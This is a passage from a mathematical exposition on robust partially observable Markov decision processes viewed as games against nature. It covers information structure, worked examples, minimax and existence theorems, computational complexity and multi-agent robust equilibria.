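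We can show that the two models are equivalent by matching their paths. A path in the robust POMDP lists states, actions and nature's choices, $(s_0,a_0,u_0,s_1,\dots)$. The corresponding path in the POSG adds the lists $f$, which the update rule determines from the states, actions and choices, so each path in one model matches exactly one path in the other. Private histories also match one to one, because the agent's extra observation in each nature state repeats one it already has. A strategy is a rule on private histories, so strategies match one to one as well. Matching strategies give matching paths the same probabilities and rewards, so their payoffs are equal. Results about POSGs therefore apply to robust POMDPs, but the existence of optimal strategies needs a separate argument because nature may have infinitely many choices.

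If nature moves first, it chooses $u$ without knowing the agent's current action. The agent states become $(s,f,u)$, because the state must include $u$ until the agent has acted. The agent still doesn't observe $u$, so only nature's information changes.

Stickiness also affects the number of states in the game. With zero stickiness and the agent moving first, nothing enters the list, and the game has only $|S|+|S|\cdot|A|$ states, although nature may have a continuum of actions in some of them. With full stickiness, nature has one real choice, but each possible $u$ leads to its own copy of the rest of the game, so there can be infinitely many states.

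The conversion also works in reverse for a large class of problems. *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Latha, Reji and colleagues, 2026) converts alternating-move POSGs into (s,a)-rectangular robust POMDPs with dynamic uncertainty, using uncertainty sets with finitely many corners. An opponent who chooses among finitely many actions is choosing among finitely many distributions of the next state, and these can serve as the corners of an uncertainty set.

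The two problems are therefore equally hard. For example, no algorithm can decide in general whether the agent can reach a target with at least a given probability. The objectives in that paper are logical goals such as reaching a target or avoiding a bad state forever. The conversion in Latha and colleagues' later paper on rewards preserves the entire distribution of the total reward, up to a constant factor, so it also works for an agent who cares about risk, such as one who maximises the average over the worst 5% of outcomes. They also show that if both sides see the state, robust MDPs are at least as hard as simple stochastic games, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

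### How a signal helps a dynamic nature

Iyengar's theorem fails under partial observation even if the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular. The counterexample of Bovy and colleagues works like this when told as a story about doors. Two machines, X and Y, each hide a prize behind door a or door b:

- X puts 200 behind door a with probability $p$, and otherwise 100 behind door b.
- Y puts 200 behind door b with probability $q$, and otherwise 100 behind door a.

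Nature picks $p$ and $q$ independently, each between 0.1 and 0.9. Before the prize is hidden, a lamp shines dim or bright with equal probability, and both players see it. If the lamp is bright, the machine is Y, and if it is dim, the machine is X with probability 0.9 and Y with probability 0.1. The agent then opens one door without knowing where the prize is.

Let the agent open door a with probability $x$ after a dim light and $y$ after a bright one. Write $q_d$ and $q_b$ for nature's choice of $q$ after dim and bright. Adding up the ways of winning, the agent's expected payoff is

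$$45-40x+50y+(135x-45)\,p+(10-15x)\,q_d+(100-150y)\,q_b.$$

Under static uncertainty nature must choose before the lamp shines, so $q_d=q_b=q$. The agent can make the payoff independent of nature's choices. Setting $x=1/3$ removes $p$, and the total coefficient of $q$ is then $105-150y$, which is 0 at $y=7/10$. The payoff is 45 − 13⅓ + 35 = 66⅔. The agent can't guarantee more, because if nature picks $p=q=1/3$, all terms in $x$ and $y$ cancel and the payoff is always 66⅔.

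Under dynamic uncertainty, nature can choose after seeing the lamp. The agent's best choice is now $x=1/3$ and $y=2/3$, which gives $65+5q_d$, so nature sets $q_d=0.1$ and the value is 65½. Nature also chooses $q_b=1/3$ and $p=83/270$, which prevents the agent from doing better.

The gap arises because a static nature chooses $q$ at a blank history, while a dynamic nature chooses it at a history that contains the lamp's signal. The signal is valuable to nature because the agent remembers it too and plays differently against Y after each light. After a dim light, the agent plays mainly against X and opens door a only a third of the time. If the machine is in fact Y, the agent earns 33⅓ + 100$q$ on average, so nature prefers a small $q$. After a bright light, the agent knows that the machine is Y and opens door a two thirds of the time, which earns 66⅔ for every $q$. If the lamp always revealed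 the machine, the agent would treat Y the same way every time, and both versions would have value 66⅔.

Planning for the wrong kind of uncertainty can be costly. The best strategy against a static nature, with $y=7/10$, guarantees only 62⅔ against a dynamic one, which replies with $q_d=0.1$ and $q_b=0.9$. The best strategy against a dynamic nature is safer. It guarantees 65½ in both cases, which is 1⅙ less than the agent could have had against a static nature. (The conference version of the paper by Bovy and colleagues lists $y=2/3$ as optimal in both cases, but the extended version has the correct 7/10 for static uncertainty.)

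Partial stickiness can give a value between those for full and zero stickiness. In an extension of the example, in which the same parameter can matter twice on one path, the value is about 74.0 with full stickiness, 71.9 with observation-based stickiness and 70.8 with zero stickiness. Nature also has to randomise in this extension, because the payoff contains terms such as $q^2$ and is no longer linear in nature's choice.

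### How seeing the action helps nature

The order of play can matter much more. In another example from the same paper, the agent chooses once between action a, which wins 300 with probability $p$, and action b, which wins 300 with probability $1-p$. Nature picks $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9. The agent sees the state, so only nature's choice is hidden.

If nature sees the action first, it responds to a with $p=0.1$ and to b with $p=0.9$. Either way the agent wins with probability 0.1, and the value is 30. If nature has to choose first, the agent can toss a coin and win with probability ½ for every $p$, which earns 150. Nature can hold the agent to 150 by picking $p=\tfrac12$. As in matching pennies, randomizing helps the agent only if the opponent can't see the outcome. The two versions differ only in whether nature's private history includes the current action.

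The size of the gap depends on the link between the two actions. If each had its own winning probability between 0.1 and 0.9, nature would set both to 0.1 and the value would be 30 in either order. In general, the order of play doesn't matter if nature can choose separately for each action and choose again at each stage. Even if nature moves first, it can then combine its best replies to all the actions into a single $u$. Only the reply to the agent's actual action matters, so nature does as well as if it had seen that action.

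Stickiness can undo this. Bovy and colleagues give an a-rectangular example with full stickiness, in which $p$ lies between 0.1 and 0.4 and $q$ is at most 0.4:

- In the first state, action a wins 300 with probability $p$. Action b wins 100 with probability ½ − $q$ and leads to a second state with probability ½.
- In the second state, a wins 100 with probability $1-p$ and b wins 100 with probability $q$.

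Suppose nature sees the agent's first action before fixing $p$ and $q$. After a, it picks $p=0.1$ and the agent earns 30. After b, it picks $p=q=0.4$ and the agent earns 10 + ½ × 60 = 40 by playing a in the second state. The value is therefore 40. If nature must fix both numbers in advance, it still wants $q=0.4$, but it needs a single $p$ that works against both first actions. The agent exploits this by starting with a with probability 1/7:

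$$\tfrac17\cdot 300p+\tfrac67\,(60-50p)=\tfrac{360}{7}\approx 51.4.$$

The terms in $p$ cancel, so nature can't lower the payoff. The order of play matters because $p$ affects both the first action and a later one, and if nature moves second, it knows which of them is still to come.

### What existing methods assume

Papers that present algorithms for robust POMDPs don't always specify which game the algorithm solves. Bovy and colleagues worked this out for six methods. The methods of Osogami (2015), El Chamie and Mostafa (2018), Saghafian (2018), and Nakao, Jiang and Shen (2021) assume that nature sees the agent's action and can change the probabilities at every stage. Those of Suilen and colleagues (2020) and Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) assume that nature fixes the probabilities before play.

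| Method | Uncertainty | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Osogami (2015) | dynamic | agent |
| El Chamie and Mostafa (2018) | dynamic | agent |
| Saghafian (2018), stated problem | static | nature |
| Saghafian (2018), algorithm | dynamic | agent |
| Suilen and colleagues (2020) | static | nature |
| Nakao, Jiang and Shen (2021) | dynamic | agent |
| Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) | static | nature |

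Saghafian's paper has two rows because its problem has one unknown model, fixed from the start, while its algorithm lets nature choose again at each stage after seeing the action. For an agent who cares only about the worst case, the result is conservative, because a guarantee that holds when nature can choose again also holds when the model is fixed. The agent may still miss a better strategy, as in the example with the doors.

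Besides the order of play and stickiness, a model must specify whether the agent observes nature's earlier choices. Nakao and colleagues assume that it does, whereas Bovy and colleagues assume that it never does. An agent that knows the past probabilities can again compute a single belief with Bayes' rule, so the problem is easier to solve, but this assumption fits fewer applications. For example, a drone can measure its position but not the probability with which the wind moved it.

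Recent work has concentrated on static uncertainty over a finite list of models. A *hidden-model POMDP* is a family of POMDPs that share states, actions and observations but differ in transition probabilities and rewards, and the agent doesn't know which one it faces. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (2025) assumes that nature picks the worst member at the start and keeps it. The method searches for a good finite-state controller by adjusting its probabilities in small steps that raise its worst-case payoff. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same worst-case criterion. When the family is finite, a fixed controller has one value in each model, and its robust value is the smallest of these. Checking the models of a large family one by one would take too long, so the paper uses verification techniques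 that find the worst one efficiently.

A finite family is a special case of an uncertainty set, but *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* notes that such a family can approximate an infinite set to any finite precision.

Fixing the model matters because it lets the agent learn which model it faces. Take a one-player, two-stage version of the two-table game in which Top gives a payoff of 1 at table A, Bottom gives 1 at table B, and the agent sees each payoff. If nature picks one table for both stages, the agent can toss a coin at the first stage, learn the table from the payoff and earn 1 at the second stage, for an expected total of 1½. If nature can switch tables between stages, the first payoff doesn't help the agent at the second stage. Nature can pick each table by a coin toss, and the value is 1.

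*Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* objects to dynamic uncertainty because, if the true environment never changes, allowing it to change at every step can make a strategy needlessly conservative. But in this example the agent learns only because nature's options are limited to the two tables. If nature could also fix a rule that draws a new table by coin toss at every stage, it would choose that rule, and the static value would fall to 1 as well.

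## When a robust decision problem has an optimal strategy

A finite game always has a Nash equilibrium, but a robust POMDP is rarely a finite game. If a transition probability can be anything between 0.05 and 0.6, nature has infinitely many choices, so the payoff table in the existence proof is infinite. The agent might then have no strategy that attains the robust value $V=\sup_\sigma\inf_\theta u(\sigma,\theta)$, only strategies that come close, or nature might have no strategy that keeps the agent's payoff from exceeding $V$. With a finite horizon or discounting, only the second problem can occur.

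### The agent can always attain the robust value

Suppose there are finitely many states, actions, observations and stages. Take strategies $\sigma^1,\sigma^2,\dots$ of the agent whose guarantees $\inf_\theta u(\sigma^k,\theta)$ approach $V$. Each strategy is a list of finitely many lotteries, so some subsequence converges to a strategy $\sigma^*$. For a fixed $\theta$, the payoff is a polynomial in the agent's action probabilities, so it is continuous in them. Since $u(\sigma^k,\theta)$ is at least the guarantee of $\sigma^k$ for every $k$, taking the limit along the subsequence gives $u(\sigma^*,\theta)\ge V$. This holds for every $\theta$, so $\sigma^*$ guarantees $V$.

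The proof requires the uncertainty set only to be nonempty, and it doesn't need perfect recall. It also works for infinite-horizon problems with discounting. A strategy is then an infinite list of lotteries, but every sequence of strategies still has a subsequence that converges at every history, and late rewards hardly affect the payoff.

The proof does not show that nature can limit the agent's payoff to $V$, which would also require $\inf_\theta\sup_\sigma u = V$. In the one-player version of the two-table game, nature picks one table for both stages, and the agent, who sees each payoff, can guarantee an expected payoff of 1½. If nature had to choose a table without a lottery, an agent who knew the choice would earn 2. If nature tosses a coin between the tables, no strategy has an expected payoff above 1½, because the agent is right half the time at the first stage and can always be right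 at the second. The coin toss therefore shows that the strategy that guarantees 1½ is optimal. It also makes the agent's problem an ordinary POMDP, in which the table is a hidden state with known probabilities.

### The finite-horizon theorem

Bovy and colleagues prove that $\sup_\sigma\inf_\theta u=\inf_\theta\sup_\sigma u$ in every finite-horizon robust POMDP, whatever the stickiness and the order of play. This was already known for robust MDPs with rectangular uncertainty sets. Their theorem also covers robust MDPs with non-rectangular sets, since an MDP is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state.

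Their proof uses an asymmetry between the players. The agent has finitely many pure strategies, because it has finitely many actions, observations and stages. (The paper's upper bound on the number of strategies counts pairs of histories and actions instead, but the proof only needs the number to be finite.) Nature has infinitely many pure plans, and Bovy and colleagues let it use lotteries over finitely many of them. Such games are called *semi-infinite*, and López and Vercher published a minimax theorem for them in 1986. The theorem requires that there be no direction in which one can move forever within the agent's strategy set while the payoff functions also permit it. The agent's lotteries form a bounded set, so there is no such direction.

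For these games the minimax theorem also has a short direct proof. Number the agent's pure strategies from 1 to $m$. Each plan $\theta$ of nature's then gives a list of $m$ payoffs,

$$w(\theta)=\big(u(1,\theta),\dots,u(m,\theta)\big),$$

and a lottery over plans gives the weighted average of their lists. Let $K$ be the set of all these averages, which is convex. If nature commits to a point $w$ of $K$, the agent's best reply earns the largest entry of $w$, so

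$$\inf_\theta\sup_\sigma u=v,\qquad\text{where } v=\inf_{w\in K}\,\max_i w_i .$$

Let $N$ be the convex set of lists whose entries are all below $v$. No point of $K$ lies in $N$. In finitely many dimensions, a hyperplane separates any two disjoint convex sets, so there are numbers $x_1,\dots,x_m$, not all zero, with $\sum_i x_iw_i\ge\sum_i x_iz_i$ for every $w$ in $K$ and $z$ in $N$. No $x_i$ is negative, because otherwise lowering $z_i$ would make the right-hand side arbitrarily large. We can therefore scale the $x_i$ to sum to 1. Letting every entry of $z$ rise towards $v$ gives $\sum_i x_iw_i\ge v$ for every $w$ in $K$, so the lottery $x$ guarantees the agent $v$. Since sup inf never exceeds inf sup, the two are equal.

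In the earlier game, action a wins 300 with probability $p$ and action b with probability $1-p$, and nature picks $p$ between 0.1 and 0.9 without seeing the action. As $p$ varies, the lists of expected winnings $(300p,\,300-300p)$ form a line segment from (30, 270) to (270, 30). The largest entry is smallest at (150, 150), so $v=150$. The line $w_1+w_2=300$ separates the segment from the lists with both entries below 150. Its coefficients, scaled to sum to 1, give the agent's optimal lottery, which is to choose a or b by tossing a fair coin.

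The last step turns lotteries over plans into behavioural strategies. Kuhn's theorem does this for the agent, whose history includes its own actions. For nature, Bovy and colleagues prove their own version of the theorem, because the game is infinite. A lottery over finitely many plans converts into a behavioural strategy as usual, but the product formula for the other direction fails. For example, if nature picks $p=0.2$ for certain at the first stage, the formula would give the same positive weight to infinitely many plans that start with this choice and differ only in what they prescribe after some other first choice. Bovy and colleagues therefore group the plans that agree at every history the strategy can reach, and give weight to only one plan from each group.

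### When nature has no worst choice

According to Bovy and colleagues, López and Vercher's theorem gives both an optimal strategy for the agent and a Nash equilibrium. The direct proof gives only the agent's strategy, and an example with one state and one uncertain number shows that there may be no equilibrium. Suppose nature picks a probability $p$ from the open interval (0, 1), and the agent, who has nothing to decide, receives 1 with probability $p$. Then $\sup\inf u=\inf\sup u=0$. Every $p$ in the interval is positive, and so is the average of any lottery over such numbers, so nature can always do better by choosing a smaller $p$. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. Bovy and colleagues' definition of a robust POMDP allows this uncertainty set because it requires only that the set is not empty.

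The theorem's equation and its conclusion about the agent are therefore correct, but the existence of an equilibrium needs a further assumption. Closing the interval is not always enough. Bovy and colleagues let nature's parameters be any real numbers, which a function then converts into probabilities, so an uncertainty set can be closed and still have no worst element:

| Nature's parameter | Probability that the agent receives 1 | What is missing |
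|---|---|---|
| $0<c<1$ | $c$ | The set is not closed |
| $c\ge 0$ | $1/(1+c)$ | The set is not bounded |
| $0\le c\le 1$ | $c$ if $c>0$, and 1 if $c=0$ | The probability is not continuous |

In all three cases the value is 0 and nature can't attain it.

When nature chooses from an open set, whether an equilibrium exists can depend on the order of play. If $p$ must lie strictly between 0.1 and 0.9 in the game with a prize of 300, and nature moves first, its optimal choice $p=\tfrac12$ is still available, so the game has an equilibrium. If nature sees the action first, the value is still 30, but nature would need $p=0.1$ or $p=0.9$ to attain it, so the game has no equilibrium.

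Without a worst case, a robustly optimal strategy also need not belong to a Nash equilibrium. Kaplowitz and colleagues prove that in their games, an agent's strategy is robustly optimal exactly when it belongs to some Nash equilibrium. One half of the proof starts from an equilibrium $(\sigma^0,\theta^0)$ and a robustly optimal strategy $\hat\sigma$. Since $\hat\sigma$ earns at least $V$ against every choice by nature and no strategy earns more than $V$ against $\theta^0$, the pair $(\hat\sigma,\theta^0)$ is also an equilibrium. This argument requires $\theta^0$ to exist. Suppose that in the open-interval game the agent may also decline and receive 0 for certain. Accepting and declining both have a worst-case value of 0, so both are robustly optimal, but accepting is strictly better for every $p$ that nature can choose, so declining belongs to no equilibrium. If $p=0$ is allowed, declining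 is a best reply to it, and the two form an equilibrium.

For many purposes the missing equilibrium does little damage. Nature can always come within any $\varepsilon>0$ of the value, so an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium always exists.

### Compact uncertainty sets

Nature has an optimal strategy if the uncertainty set is compact (closed and bounded, for finitely many real parameters) and the transition probabilities depend continuously on the parameters.

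1. A pure plan of nature's is a finite list of choices. Nature's history includes its own earlier choices, of which there are infinitely many possibilities, but a pure plan determines them. The plan therefore needs just one element of $\mathcal U$ for each possible sequence of observations and agent's actions.
2. These lists form a compact set. Stickiness only requires some entries of the list to have equal parameter values, and equalities survive when we take limits.
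3. The agent's payoff from each pure strategy is a polynomial in the transition probabilities, so it varies continuously with nature's plan. The payoff lists $w(\theta)$ then form a compact set in $m$ dimensions, and so does the set $K$ of their averages. The largest entry of a list is a continuous function, which attains its minimum on $K$.

The third step requires the number of dimensions to be finite, and it is, because the agent has a finite number $m$ of pure strategies. The minimum lies on the boundary of $K$, because otherwise nature could lower every entry a little. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point on the boundary is an average of at most $m$ payoff lists, so nature never needs to randomise over more than $m$ plans. Allowing lotteries over infinitely many plans would not help nature, since in finitely many dimensions the average of any distribution over the lists already lies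 in $K$.

Under static uncertainty, nature's optimal lottery is a probability distribution over models, which statisticians call a *least favourable prior*. The agent's optimal strategy is a best reply to this prior, so it is also optimal for someone who believes that chance drew the model from it. But a best reply to the prior need not be optimal in the robust problem. Against $p=\tfrac12$ in the game with a prize of 300, always choosing $a$ earns 150, the same as tossing a coin, but it guarantees only 30.

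### Uncertainty sets with finitely many corners

A more direct route works for many uncertainty sets, because nature needs only finitely many choices. Suppose the possible distributions for each state-action pair form a polytope, the set of all weighted averages of finitely many corners. An interval of probabilities, for example, is a polytope with two corners. If the uncertainty set is also (s,a)-rectangular and the uncertainty is dynamic, Latha and colleagues turn the robust POMDP into a POSG in which nature's actions are the corners.

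A lottery over corners reproduces any point of the polytope. If the caregiver's nature wants the baby to become hungry with probability 0.1, and the range is 0.05 to 0.6, it can draw 0.6 with probability 1/11 and 0.05 otherwise. This gives

$$\tfrac{1}{11}\times0.6+\tfrac{10}{11}\times0.05=0.1 .$$

The agent can't observe nature's draw, so the next state has the same distribution as before.

This works over several stages because, under dynamic uncertainty, each of nature's choices affects at most one transition on any path, so the probability of a path is linear in each choice. If nature draws a corner independently for each choice, the expected product of the transition probabilities equals the product of their expected values, and the probability of every path is unchanged.

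When uncertainty is static, restricting nature to the corners of the uncertainty set can change the value of the problem. Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability $p$ between 0 and 1, which stays the same for two tosses, and the agent receives 1 if the tosses agree and 0 otherwise. The probability of agreement is $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which is ½ at $p=\tfrac12$. If nature had to draw $p$ from the corners 0 and 1, the tosses would always agree and the value would double to 1. The compactness argument still applies, and nature's optimal choice is $p=\tfrac12$.

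Static uncertainty does no harm if each parameter matters at most once on every path. In the game with two machines and a lamp, where both parameters must lie between 0.1 and 0.9, nature's optimal static choice was $p=q=\tfrac13$. Nature can instead draw each parameter before play, taking 0.9 with probability 7/24 and 0.1 otherwise. Each parameter still averages 1/3, and the payoff is linear in $p$ and $q$, so the agent's expected payoff is the same.

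### What nature and the agent know in the converted game

In a rectangular robust POMDP, nature chooses a separate distribution for every state at once, so the distribution that applies can depend on the current state even if nature doesn't know that state. Suppose the agent secretly lays down heads or tails, the hidden state records the choice, and nature then sets the probability of its own coin showing heads. The agent wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 otherwise. Because rectangularity lets nature set a different probability for each state, it can choose tails for the heads state and heads for the tails state, and win every time. The agent's value is therefore −1, whereas in matching pennies it is 0.

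Latha and colleagues therefore let nature's strategy in the POSG assign a lottery to every state, including states nature can't tell apart, and they show how to rewrite such games as ordinary POSGs. One way is to let each of nature's actions specify a corner for every state. With ten states and three corners each, nature then has a large but finite number of actions, $3^{10}=59{,}049$, for each of the agent's actions. To model an opponent who doesn't know the state, one can let nature choose before the agent does, or give both states the same parameter, which abandons rectangularity.

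The finite existence theorem now gives an equilibrium, provided that the players have perfect recall. The players in Latha and colleagues' model may lack perfect recall, because their strategies depend only on observations. The robust POMDP and the POSG have the same sup inf with or without perfect recall.

The guessing game, which has no equilibrium if player 1 forgets the first choice, can also be written as a robust POMDP. In an opening stage, nature sets the probability, anywhere from 0 to 1, that the guess is L, and the hidden state records the guess. The agent then makes its two choices with blank observations. The horizon is three stages and the uncertainty set is the interval [0, 1], so the lack of an equilibrium is not due to an infinite horizon or a missing worst case. The agent still has an optimal strategy, which is to toss a coin for each choice.

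When Latha and colleagues convert a POSG to a robust POMDP, they store nature's latest action in the next state, hidden from both players. Different corners of each polytope then lead to entirely different states, so each point of the polytope represents exactly one lottery over nature's actions. The reward can also depend on the action nature took.

### Agents who care about risk

Because the conversions preserve the distribution of the total reward up to a constant factor, they work for every criterion that depends only on this distribution. Latha and colleagues call these criteria *law-invariant* and study four of them:

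- the expected reward;
- the expected reward minus $\lambda$ times its variance, for a chosen $\lambda\ge0$;
- the *conditional value-at-risk*, which is the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes;
- the *entropic risk* $\frac1\theta\ln\mathbb E[e^{\theta X}]$ of a total reward $X$, where a negative number $\theta$ expresses an aversion to risk.

If the reward is multiplied by $c$, the first and third criteria are too. The others also need a new $\lambda$ or $\theta$.

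The equality of the two models' values doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, because the finite theorem relies on payoffs that are linear in each player's lottery. Suppose nature secretly sets the probability $q$ that a machine is of type 1 and not type 2. The agent then picks action 1, which pays 2 on type 1, or action 2, which pays 1 on type 2. A wrong action pays nothing. For an agent who cares about the expected reward, the value is 2/3. Now let the agent care about the average over the worst three quarters of outcomes. By tossing a fair coin it guarantees 1/3, and no other lottery guarantees more. But if nature has to commit first, the best it can do is $q=5/12$. Action 1 then pays 2 with probability 5/12. Leaving out the best quarter of outcomes, the agent's average is

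$$\frac{2\times(5/12-1/4)}{3/4}=\frac49 ,$$

and action 2 gives the same. Since 1/3 is less than 4/9, the game has no equilibrium. The agent needs to randomise to hide its choice, but randomising makes its own reward riskier.

Penalising the variance can cause the same difficulty, but entropic risk can't, because it is an increasing function of an expected value. For negative $\theta$, the agent maximises $\mathbb E[-e^{\theta X}]$, so we can replace the total reward in the payoff table with $-e^{\theta X}$ and apply the finite theorem.

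### How hard it is to compute the value

An optimal strategy can be hard to find even when one is known to exist. Latha and colleagues ask whether the agent can guarantee at least, or more than, a given number $c$. They obtain the following results for robust POMDPs with rectangular polytopes.

| Reward | Expected value, or average over the worst outcomes | Variance penalty, or entropic risk |
|---|---|---|
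| Finite horizon | PSPACE-hard, decidable | PSPACE-hard, decidable |
| Total or long-run average, no last stage | undecidable | undecidable |
| Discounted, no last stage | can be approximated, but "more than $c$?" is undecidable | can be approximated; deciding the threshold is open |

The lower bounds already hold for ordinary POMDPs, where nature has no choice. For the finite horizon, the proof starts from the PSPACE-hard problem of deciding whether an agent can avoid a bad event with certainty. The agent receives a reward only at the last stage, and only if the event has not occurred, so it can achieve the highest possible value exactly when it can avoid the event with certainty.

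With discounting, one can approximate the value by stopping after enough stages, but an approximation can't settle a comparison with $c$ when the value equals $c$. When the criterion is the average over the worst outcomes, the proof uses a reward of 1 for reaching a target, discounted by the time it takes. The average over the worst 5% is then positive exactly when the agent reaches the target with probability greater than 95%, and no algorithm can decide in general whether some strategy achieves this.

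Latha and colleagues show that the question is decidable for a finite horizon by writing it as a formula about real numbers. The formula states that the agent has action probabilities for which a polynomial inequality holds whatever probabilities nature uses. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide such formulas. Entropic risk needs an additional argument because it involves powers of $e$. Latha and colleagues leave the exact complexity open. If the agent remembers its own actions and cares about the expected reward, the sequence form gives an exponential-time algorithm, as it does for other zero-sum POSGs.

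If both sides see the state, problems with expected discounted reward or expected long-run average reward are much easier. Both lie in NP and in coNP, so "yes" and "no" answers both have short, checkable proofs. For logical goals under partial observation, Latha and colleagues find that deciding whether the agent can reach a target on every possible path, including paths of probability zero, is complete for exponential time. Deciding whether it can reach the target with probability 1 has the same complexity if nature sees the state, and is an open problem if nature doesn't.

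### Discounted problems with no last stage

Bovy and colleagues leave open whether a discounted robust POMDP with no last stage has an equilibrium, or even satisfies $\sup\inf u=\inf\sup u$. Their proof doesn't extend directly to this case, because the agent has infinitely many pure strategies and the payoff lists have infinitely many entries, but one can use Sion's minimax theorem to handle it.

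Sion's theorem concerns a payoff $f(x,y)$, where $x$ comes from a compact convex set $X$ and $y$ from a convex set $Y$. If $f$ is linear and continuous in each variable, then

$$\max_{x\in X}\,\inf_{y\in Y} f(x,y)=\inf_{y\in Y}\,\max_{x\in X} f(x,y).$$

Linearity can be weakened to quasi-concavity in $x$ and quasi-convexity in $y$, and continuity can also be weakened. Only $X$ has to be compact, so we can let $X$ contain the agent's strategies and put no restriction on the uncertainty set.

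$X$ is the set of the agent's realization plans from the sequence form, now with infinitely many weights $x(h,a)$. The linear equations for these weights also hold for limits and averages of plans, so $X$ is convex and compact. The expected reward of each stage is linear in the weights, and late rewards contribute little to the discounted total, so the total is linear and continuous. $Y$ is the set of nature's lotteries over finitely many plans. The payoff is an average over the lottery, so it is linear in $y$, and one can choose a notion of convergence on these lotteries that makes every such average continuous.

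Sion's theorem therefore shows that if the agent has perfect recall, every discounted robust POMDP with finitely many states, actions and observations has a value and an optimal strategy for the agent. This holds for any non-empty uncertainty set, any stickiness and either order of play. These conditions do not guarantee an equilibrium, as the open-interval example shows.

If the uncertainty set is compact and the transition probabilities are continuous, nature also has an optimal lottery. Its plans are now infinite lists, but the set of plans is still compact, and so is the set of lotteries over them. The argument that the agent has an optimal strategy then works for nature too.

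This lottery may have to cover infinitely many plans. Suppose nature secretly picks heads or tails at every stage, the agent guesses and then sees the result, and a correct guess gives a reward of 1. The uncertainty set has only two elements. With $\gamma=0.9$ the value is ½ ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 5, and nature can hold the agent to this by tossing a fair coin at every stage. If nature instead draws one of finitely many sequences fixed before play, the agent eventually works out which one and guesses correctly from then on, so it gets more than 5. A behavioural strategy in an infinite game may therefore have no equivalent lottery over finitely many plans, although in a finite-horizon game it always does.

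Sion's theorem isn't necessary if the uncertainty set is a rectangular polytope and the uncertainty is dynamic. Restricting nature's choices to the corners gives a discounted POSG with finite sets, and the proof by shortened games already shows that such a game has an equilibrium.

With the long-run average reward, even the agent may have no optimal strategy. The Big Match becomes a robust decision problem if nature sets the probability of Left at each stage without seeing the agent's choice. Its value is ½, but the agent can guarantee any amount below ½ and not ½ itself.

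### Robustness to false observations

In the *state-adversarial* MDPs of Kaplowitz and colleagues, only the agent's observations are uncertain. In each state $s$, the adversary may report any state in a given finite set $B(s)$. We can write such a game as a robust POMDP with dynamic uncertainty in the observation probabilities. The possible distributions of the report in state $s$ form a polytope whose corners are the individual reports in $B(s)$.

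The adversary therefore always has a worst-case choice, and an equilibrium exists both with a finite horizon and with discounting. Kaplowitz and colleagues' proof for the infinite horizon, like the argument with Sion's theorem, relies on compact strategy sets and the small weight of late rewards. The main difference is that their proof requires both players' strategy sets to be compact, which finite sets of reports guarantee.

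Their equilibria allow both players to use their full histories, which can help either side. In their two-stage example, the agent can guarantee 0.25 if neither player has any memory, but only 0 if both remember everything, because the adversary can adapt its second report to the agent's first action. In a version of the Atari game Freeway with a horizon of 12, memory helps the agent. The agent's value is about 0.759 if neither player has memory and 0.817 if both do, compared with 0.857 without an adversary.

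Kaplowitz and colleagues compute these strategies by converting the problem into a POSG in which one player sees everything, then applying a version of heuristic search value iteration. Running time grows quickly with the horizon. On randomly generated games with four actions, every two additional stages multiplied it by roughly 20 to 30, and a game with ten stages and 3.1 million states took about 37 minutes on a laptop.

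## Several agents facing uncertain probabilities

With a single agent, nature picks the probabilities that minimize the agent's payoff. With two agents, the probabilities that are worst for one may be best for the other, so the model has to specify whose payoff nature minimizes.

He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, give a one-shot game in which the choice matters. Each player chooses A or B, and the payoffs are as follows, player 1's first:

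| | Player 2 chooses A | Player 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses A | 1, 1 | 0.2, 0.2 |
| Player 1 chooses B | 0.2, 0.7 | 2$p$, 1 − $p$ |

The players know only that $p$ lies between 0.2 and 0.4. If both choose A, a player who switches gets 0.2 instead of 1, so (A, A) is an equilibrium for every $p$. Whether (B, B) is an equilibrium depends on the definition used.

- **Separate worst cases.** Player 1 assumes $p=0.2$ and expects 0.4. Player 2 assumes $p=0.4$ and expects 0.6, but could get 0.7 by switching to A. So (B, B) is not an equilibrium.
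- **One nature against the total.** The total payoff is $1+p$, so nature picks $p=0.2$ and the players get 0.4 and 0.8. Switching would give them 0.2 and 0.7, so (B, B) is an equilibrium.
- **Equilibrium under every model.** At $p=0.4$ player 2 would switch, so (B, B) fails. He and Parker reserve the name "robust Nash equilibrium" for profiles that pass this test.

### A separate worst case for each player

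Aghassi and Bertsimas introduced the first definition in 2006, for one-shot games with uncertain payoffs. They proved that an equilibrium exists if the set of possible payoffs is bounded. The players may assume contradictory values of $p$, such as 0.2 and 0.4. But whatever $p$ is, each player is still guaranteed at least the amount they expect, as long as the others keep to their strategies.

Kardeş, Ordóñez and Hall (2011), in *Discounted Robust Stochastic Games and an Application to Queueing Control*, extend the result to stochastic games. They assume finitely many players, states and actions, discounted payoffs, and closed and bounded sets of possible rewards and transition probabilities. Every player sees the state and uses a stationary strategy, and nature can choose afresh at every visit to a state. Let $x_i$ be player $i$'s lottery over actions in state $s$, and $\mathcal U_s$ the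 uncertainty set there. If the other players' strategies are fixed, player $i$'s robust values satisfy

$$w_i(s)=\max_{x_i}\,\min_{u\in\mathcal U_s}\,\mathbb E_{a\sim(x_i,x_{-i})}\Big[R_{i,u}(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_u(s'\mid s,a)\,w_i(s')\Big].$$

The proof first fixes the other players' strategies, so that player $i$ faces a robust MDP. The equation has exactly one solution, for the same reason as Shapley's. The proof then maps each strategy profile to the set of profiles of best replies to it. Shizuo Kakutani's 1941 generalisation of Brouwer's theorem guarantees that this map has a fixed point, provided that each set is nonempty and convex and that limits of best replies are best replies to the limit. Any such fixed point is an equilibrium.

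Each player's set of best replies is convex because players judge a lottery by its worst-case payoff over the uncertain parameters. For fixed parameters, a player's payoff is linear in their own lottery, and a minimum of linear functions is concave. The average of two best replies is therefore at least as good as either, so it is also a best reply.

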